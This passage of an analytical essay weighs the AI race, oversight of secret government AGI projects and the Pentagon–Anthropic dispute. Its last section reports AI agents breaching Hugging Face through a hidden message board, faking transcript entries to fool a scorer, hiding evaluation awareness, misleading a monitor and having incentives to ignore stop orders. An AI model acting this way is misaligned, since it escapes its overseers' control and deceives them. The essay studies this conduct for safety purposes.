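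In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people could not meaningfully control superhuman AI at all, so it would take power from the states that built it instead of giving them more. If he is right, no state can win the race, whatever happens to the military balance. Supporters of racing reject this premise. It is much stronger than the one Katzke and Futerman need, since their argument works even if control is merely difficult.

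Even if a country wins the race and keeps control of its AI, a small group could still seize power there, like the six Cordwood conspirators. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI with a decisive advantage over foreign armies would give the few people who command it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. They add that a fast, secret project would leave little room for democratic oversight.

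### Whether both sides would hold back

These dangers do not by themselves make restraint the best choice, because each government must also consider what the other will do. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but wants to race if the other races. In their example, both states score 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (The paper's table gives these results only if the column player's score comes first in each pair.)

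With these scores, a government needs little confidence in its rival to choose restraint. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. This threshold depends heavily on the illustrative score of 10 for mutual restraint. If that score were only 3, a government would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. And if a state valued racing while its rival held back more than mutual restraint, the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

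The paper gives an example in which racing is rational. American leaders believe that if they build a superintelligence, they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They also believe that if they hold back, China has a 20 percent chance of building one, which they consider equally bad whether or not China can control it. Racing is then the smaller risk. But if the American project also had a separate 15 percent chance of provoking an equally ruinous war, its total risk would rise to 23.5 percent, and holding back would be safer. The argument for restraint therefore depends on the danger of war as well as the danger of losing control, unless China becomes much less likely to go ahead.

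Alvin Wang Graylin says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that it is a misunderstanding to think China will keep racing if the United States slows down. China's emphasis on applied AI is consistent with his view but does not prove it.

Promises would help only if each side could check them. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their paper for Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic, arguing that military and civilian AI are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Both views could be partly right, since a huge training project is easier to notice than the purpose of the model it produces. The politics are also unpromising, since Trump said in late September 2026 that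 he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is still a serious competitor and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He also argues for racing on safety grounds, under a heading that an Aalborg University course page lists as "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". The idea is that a country far enough ahead can slow down when the work becomes dangerous and still keep its lead.

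The race model supports him on this point. At full enmity, a lead of 0.8 instead of 0.2 reduces the probability of disaster from 80 percent to 20 percent. In the model, though, the leader gets its advantage by luck. A real government has to build its lead, and if it does so by skipping tests or by frightening its rival into a faster programme, it may not gain the extra safety. A large lead could give engineers more time, but it could also give a rival more reason to bomb their data centres. Katzke and Futerman expect an attack in that situation.

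Aschenbrenner's plan for the government to take over leading laboratories depends on three premises, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts. Capabilities must rise quickly, the military stakes must be decisive, and the AI must remain controllable. Katzke and Futerman share the first two premises but disagree with Aschenbrenner about control and how rivals would respond. Dubach thinks research on deceptive behaviour in AI weakens the case for optimism about control.

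Another objection is that the argument could help create the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that his talk of national survival makes a dangerous world more likely. This objection has some force because enmity is a cause of disaster in the race model. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong.

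Officials who want to be first often make a more modest argument. Jay Clayton, who chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, says that coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that being first would put the United States in a better position to deal with them (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (South China Morning Post, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Neither official gave a probability or compared the risk of coming second with that of losing control.

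Clayton's position does not depend on a decisive advantage, because even a modest lead could help a country find weaknesses in its own networks before an enemy does. But this supports the weaker conclusion that a country should stay ahead in AI generally, not that it should race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction and do not object to a general technological lead.

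He also argues that speed and safety need not conflict. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he opposed a pause in September 2026 and compared AI with aviation, where the United States promoted the industry and its safety together. After the Force's first meeting, he said, "We have to lead and lead responsibly", and the group set up committees on incident reporting and critical infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

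The comparison with aviation suits today's AI systems fairly well. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI systems that had slipped their constraints breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators can study such an incident, and engineers can correct the fault. The comparison suits a superintelligence much less well, because aviation became safer through thousands of crashes that the rest of the world survived, and the world might not survive losing control of a superintelligence.

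People who fear losing control do not always oppose competition. In testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) warned that a superintelligence built by any nation under present conditions could cause an existential crisis. He thought the danger was greater if a hostile nation built it, and he recommended a strategy to "protect, promote, and prepare".

### Whether the prize exists

The political scientist James Fearon, in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a superintelligent AI would be unlikely to free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He thus disputes the premise shared by Aschenbrenner and "The Manhattan Trap". North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous even for the United States.

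To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks and choose its movements at random. Even a near-perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities.

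This argument is strong on known weapons and engineering limits but weaker on abilities that nobody can yet describe. Fearon accepts that it would fail if an AI could control the minds of a country's leaders. If he is right about the rest, coming second would be much less frightening, and governments would have less reason to race. In the two-team example, lowering the follower's enmity from 1 to 0.2 eliminates the risk of disaster. The case made in The Manhattan Trap would also be much weaker, including its claim that an escaped superintelligence could almost certainly defeat any army.

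But the danger of losing control would remain. An AI could cause enormous harm without overcoming a nuclear arsenal, and Fearon himself expects AGI to help terrorists develop biological weapons. He says he has no considered view on AI systems as independent threats. His argument also can reassure only governments that believe it, which is why Mueller pays so much attention to what leaders expect.

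### The period before AGI

In her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may come before AGI arrives, because wars grow out of uncertainty about what rivals can do and how they will respond. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while they were still learning what to expect from each other. AI makes that harder because outsiders cannot easily see progress in private code and data, whereas they can count missiles. A long period of half-finished, secret systems would give governments many chances to misjudge one another.

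She therefore argues that faster development could be safer, provided rivals can monitor it. They would need to see test results and how much computing power is in use, but not the designs. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises and to warn leaders how an enemy might interpret a blockade or sanctions.

The conclusion about speed depends on that openness. A fast race in secret would leave governments just as uncertain and give them less time to correct mistakes. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it, so competition tends to produce secrecy. Her hope for better forecasts also conflicts with Fearon's paper in the same volume. He argues that nobody can test a system's predictions about wars that have never happened, so leaders would struggle to tell good advice from bad.

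Brundage believes speed is itself a danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. At that pace the strategic balance could change within weeks, and a government that feared for its nuclear deterrent might attack based on poor information. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which partly explains why she worries more about a long period of confusion. If Brundage's timing is more accurate, that period will be short and governments will have little time to build the openness she wants.

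The risk of war could well be greater before AGI than after it because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, preventive attacks make sense only before a rival finishes building it. But Kreps's argument does not show that the risk of losing control is also greater in that period. She considers objections about mistaken outputs and leaders who rely on them too heavily. She does not discuss a system that resists its operators, which becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow.

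Her proposal is also hard to reconcile with the race model. Showing rivals how capable each project is might prevent a war that starts from a misjudgement, but the leading project might also learn that it has to cut safety to stay ahead. Some forms of openness avoid part of this problem. Brundage suggests joint research on AI safety and talks between the safety teams of different countries. These would reveal less about who is winning, and they could reduce enmity if each side came to believe that the other's success would not be a disaster.

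## How secrecy and military command change oversight

A government that hides an AGI project from its rivals also hides it from most of the people who might notice a fault. Private laboratories keep secrets too, but their staff can resign and talk, outside testers can examine their models, and millions of customers encounter errors. In a classified project, the state decides who may examine the system, and telling an unauthorized person about it can be a crime. Military command makes an order to stop easier to enforce because everyone answers to one chain of authority, but it also leaves fewer people outside that chain who know enough to ask for such an order.

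### From a researcher to someone who can stop the work

Suppose an engineer training the next version of Cordwood finds that it follows orders in tests but ignores some of them when nothing suggests it is being tested. If she works on an ordinary commercial product, she tells her team leader and the company's safety staff, who tell the executives. The executives may prefer to keep to their schedule, but outsiders might find the same fault, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). She could also report the fault to the authorities, and a California law passed in 2025 protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks. Or she could resign and speak publicly, although this can cost her money. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that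 put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. None of this lets her stop the training, but it gives the executives reason to expect that the fault will become public.

A researcher on a classified project needs a security clearance before she can do the work. The clearance makes her eligible to see secrets up to a certain level, but she also needs a reason to know each one. The most sensitive American programmes are further divided into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. The specialist best able to check her result might work in the next building and hold a top-secret clearance, but still have no right to see it.

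Compartments limit what a spy in one of them can learn about the others, and they help keep secret what made Cordwood disobey, which an enemy could exploit. But a fault can leave traces in several compartments. If one team sees strange test results and another sees strange network traffic, only someone with access to both can connect them, and that person is usually a senior official with little time to study either.

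Congress is supposed to provide an outside check on the Pentagon. US law generally requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees before it starts a special access programme, the most tightly held kind of secret programme, and to report on such programmes every year. The defence secretary can restrict especially sensitive details to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Those few legislators cannot easily ask an independent AI researcher whether what they heard makes sense.

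They also depend on what the department tells them. Congress required 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI could draft one in five hours instead of 200. Faster drafting may get more complete reports to Congress on time, but it also means that fewer officials work through the evidence themselves, and it would make no sense to have Cordwood draft the report on itself.

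The engineer's last formal route is an inspector general, an official who investigates a department from within and can hear classified complaints. The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it may not cover her. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a danger from AI may be hard to prove when experts disagree about whether it exists. The engineer's evidence is a worrying test result, and nobody has yet been harmed. One proposal would protect her if she reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

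### Safeguards for a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has put all AGI development into one project under its direct control. The paper takes no position on whether the government should do this. It proposes seven safeguards based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

The first is a set of rules for reporting bad news to senior leaders. Technical teams would report on a fixed schedule, and also whenever they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

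Researchers who disagreed with their managers would have a separate dissent channel, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the researcher's chain of command, would have to resolve the dispute, whereas many government dissent channels require leaders to do little more than read the complaint. The researcher could remain anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal.

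The second safeguard lets any member of the technical staff pause a training run, much as Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop the line. The request would go to a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. The first pause would be short because an AGI project also has to worry about saboteurs. The staff member might have to justify the pause within an hour, more senior people would have to approve an extension, and a board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, since the data centre would have no link to outside networks.

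The third and most important safeguard is the board, whose members would be civilians with the technical knowledge to judge a model's risks. Congress would give them binding authority. The engineers would need approval from a supermajority of the board at four points: before the main stage of training, after it, before staff used the model internally, and before anyone gave it wider access to data or other systems. Each time, they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in its setting, so the burden of proof would fall on the people who want to continue. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants, has weaker powers, because the Energy Department must answer its recommendations but can reject them.

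The fourth safeguard is to have two separate teams of internal critics. Auditors would look for flaws in the project's safety methods, and the other team would only estimate the probability of disaster, so that nobody had to judge a risk and defend a schedule at the same time. The remaining safeguards are a division to plan for diplomatic crises, a laboratory project to develop ways of verifying compliance with international agreements, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research.

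Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. The project would therefore probably have to pause if it followed its own rules. A government that created the project to beat a rival would want to relax the rules at that point. The board could refuse, but its independence would depend on who appointed and could dismiss its members. The paper does not cover the wider danger of concentrated power.

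### Whether one project would be safer than several

The best argument for centralising is security. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, RAND has found that without government help it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI. If a model were stolen, no domestic order to stop could reach the people who had it. Centralising would also end the competition that leads companies to reserve the right to relax their safeguards when others do. If one of five companies pauses, the other four continue, whereas a single authority could halt them all.

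But a single project can make the same mistake everywhere. If its tests miss the fault in Cordwood, no second laboratory will be using different methods that might find it, and academics cannot criticise work they have never seen. Hastings-Woodhouse would give rival approaches to safety their own teams. This would help, but the teams would still share an employer and a deadline. The project would also give its commander more power than the head of any one company has now. A minister could use that power to impose a pause, but the six Cordwood conspirators could also use it for their own ends.

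In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher rate the danger of losing control as high under both an American national project and today's mostly private development. They think centralising would reduce the danger of misuse from high to low, but raise the dangers of war and of a bad political order becoming permanent from medium to high. Barnett and Scher are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI work, and their ratings are opinions. People who are more optimistic about controlling AI would rate the danger of losing control lower under both arrangements. Still, the ratings fit the engineer's case, because centralising helps against thieves and competitors but not with a fault that nobody in the project recognises, or that is never reported to the person with authority to stop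 the work.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about whether a private supplier may limit what the military does with its AI. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

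In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met him on 24 February 2026 and called the concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

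Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
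| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | For the government, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | The court's order blocks the designation | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

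The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it, because the second law covers a wider range of people who might interfere with a system.

The government mainly argues that commanders must be able to rely on a tool in combat. It cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation breached its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The appeals court found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives, whatever the company's motives. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*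 adds the democratic argument that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how the country fights. A supplier that can withhold its technology or set conditions on its use takes part of that decision away from them.

Anthropic replied that the Pentagon had known about the limits when it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve them. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the appeals court accepted.

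The two courts disagreed about motive as well. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court's majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

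The two courts also drew different conclusions about Anthropic's influence over its model. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Lin treated that as a serious weakness in the government's case. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

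On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the decision would expose American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government replied that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

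For oversight of an AGI programme, the facts of the case matter more than who wins it. Anthropic had written limits, but it could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude. The military version gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The company therefore could not notice a fault in classified use or halt the system. Its power lay in refusing to sell on certain terms, and the designation still in force makes such a refusal more costly for any supplier.

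Whether that makes the military safer is debatable. A company that understands its model's weaknesses may be the only party willing to rule out a dangerous use. But a minister who cannot be sure a system will work when ordered has also lost some control over it to unelected executives. The case offers little evidence about disobedient AI, because both sides were arguing over how a system that follows instructions should be used.

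### Three people in ten posts

If suppliers have little say, more depends on the checks inside the department. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of some of these checks on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI. The council that brings together people doing this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and after it resumed it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

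The division's staff attributed the missed meetings to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. They also told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. That office now belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose staff also develop the technology.

The auditors surveyed officials in charge of ten of more than 300 AI projects, on tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six had found risks in using their systems in the field, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which has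 less force than a formal department instruction.

The review covered a small sample of ten projects, all of them ordinary military AI. Some were at an early stage, most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and the published accounts do not describe a system that escaped its operators. Still, the review is direct evidence about the kind of internal check that a classified project would have to rely on. An engineer's complaint needs somebody to read it, and seven of the ten projects in this division had nobody in place to do so.

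The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and deal with the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. It has also reduced its capacity to test weapons independently. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though some staff later returned, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO warned that if the shortages continued, the office would struggle to oversee the tests that show whether weapons work.

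More encouragingly, Congress asked for the review of responsible AI, and the auditors questioned officials and published their findings. A compartmented AGI project might receive an equally thorough audit, but hardly anyone could read it.

### Two secret programmes that continued

The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a national AGI effort, is also the usual example of a programme that continued after its original purpose had gone. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, the following month, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first bomb test took place in July. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, later testified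 that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after the surrender.

Secrecy kept most of the government from asking whether the work should go on. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, dropped an inquiry into one of the Manhattan Project's sites because the secretary of war asked him to. He received his first full briefing in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. That July, Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb. They sent it up through the project's military command, and Truman apparently never saw it. The government had a civilian advisory committee with a panel of four physicists, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the physicists were not full members and their advice was not binding.

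Even so, the people in charge of the Manhattan Project kept control of it. They still wanted the bomb after Germany's defeat because the war with Japan continued and they had already discussed using it there. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission, and the military obeyed. The project is therefore better evidence that secrecy can keep people from reconsidering a decision than that it makes the decision impossible to reverse. A bomb is also easier to hold back than an AI, because it cannot act on its own or copy itself.

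The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer parallel to the danger. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and left a note about it. A supervisor reportedly failed to record the removal in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

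Alibek's story is second-hand, but the concealment that followed is well documented. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. Some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Investigators led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then the programme had continued for more than a decade after an accident that would have forced a public inquiry in a more open country.

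Soviet leaders wanted the weapons for most of those years, so this too was mainly a reckless policy. The end of the programme fits the definition better. According to Alibek, Mikhail Gorbachev signed an order in 1990 to stop Biopreparat's offensive work, but its director had inserted a paragraph telling the organisation to keep its plants ready for production. If he is right, the programme's own managers weakened an order from the head of state, who may not have noticed.

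The comparison has limits. The Soviet Union had no independent legislature or free press for most of the period, and it had to hide the whole programme because the treaty made it illegal. An American AGI project would be legal, and its existence would probably be public even if its test results were secret. The accident was also easier to contain than an escaped AI might be, since anthrax rarely spreads between people. Foreign inspectors visited several Biopreparat sites in the early 1990s, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to them, so outsiders could not confirm that the work there had ended.

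## How an AI system can act outside its operators' direction

Ordinary training, without any sabotage, could explain why one version of Cordwood obeyed orders in tests and ignored some of them elsewhere. Developers train an AI agent by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and hope it learns what they meant. In the summer of 2026, two companies and a government institute reported that AI agents had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. These events support some parts of the theory of how AI escapes direction, although all of them involved civilian models in tests.

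### From an imperfect score to an unwanted aim

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want. If the grader rewards Cordwood for every night without a recorded intrusion, Cordwood can score well by keeping intruders out or by turning off the recording.

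Researchers call the second solution reward hacking, and they have known about it for years. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. A much newer OpenAI agent had to recreate a software package. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

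A system can also learn the wrong aim while earning perfect scores. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin, and no one could have told the difference from its earlier scores.

The evidence for large language models is less direct. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack on Hugging Face. During the run, the model increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and probed the limits of its tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI concluded only that this "may have contributed" to what happened later. Anthropic examined its own training to explain similar misconduct but found no single cause. Some training transcripts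 contained the faulty reasoning, but it did not become more common as training continued.

Training can therefore strengthen unwanted behaviour, but the claim that it gives a model a lasting aim is still an inference. The model might instead have habits that appear under particular conditions. The difference would matter to Cordwood's ministry. It could look for a bad habit by recreating those conditions, but a wrong aim might lead to behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

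### Why different aims can lead to the same behaviour

An AI agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Passwords, computing time and internet access help with almost any task, and an agent cannot finish its task if it is switched off.

Suppose an AI system scores 1 for each task it finishes and 0 for each it doesn't, and its operators order it to stop one task in ten. It averages 0.9 if it obeys those orders and finishes the other tasks, but 1 if it ignores the orders and finishes every task. Training on this score would favour disobedience once the system found a way to disobey, even though nobody meant to reward it.

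The developers could give Cordwood points for stopping, but the number is hard to choose. If stopping earns fewer points than finishing, Cordwood still has an incentive to ignore a stop order, and if stopping earns more, it has an incentive to provoke one. Equal scores remove both incentives but give Cordwood no reason to keep the stop mechanism working when it installs new software.

This argument assumes that an agent predicts the consequences of its actions and pursues something like a high score. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that some agents do. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible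 to break into in the required way.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

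Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their strings at once, and the days of hacking did not raise their scores.

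The incident shows that agents will seek access to reach another goal, and that the search can spread beyond the original task. Some stopped their own tasks to collect credentials that might help the group. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One agent paused over the harm it might do, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

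There is less evidence here that agents avoid interruption. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, some waited, and one told the others that a password no longer worked. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had lost access before they could react, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it learned of a shutdown in advance and could prevent it.

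### Why tests can miss the fault

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each model had to find hidden information on a fictional company's network. Each was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

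In four test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the company had nothing to do with the test.

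In its June 2026 pre-release assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and better than that of other developers' models, though sometimes reckless. In September, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

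A system might also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, and the model did not always mention it in its written reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. Measuring how much evaluation awareness improves a model's behaviour is harder than detecting it, because it requires a comparison with how the model acts when it is sure that nobody is testing it.

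Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a test. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying their results to the real world.

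Reading a model's reasoning sometimes helps detect such behavior. OpenAI calculated that its monitoring system, if it had been running on those tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims that it was in a simulation were persuasive enough to mislead the monitor too.

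Agents may also alter the records that investigators rely on. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from OpenAI agents and found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes they found were small trials, and in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But there was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

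### Whether these were only badly designed tests

A common reply is that the agents did what they were told in tests that people had set up badly. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Its models had been told to break into a target and wrongly assured that they had no internet access, so they could reasonably assume that the systems they reached were part of the exercise. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the July attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

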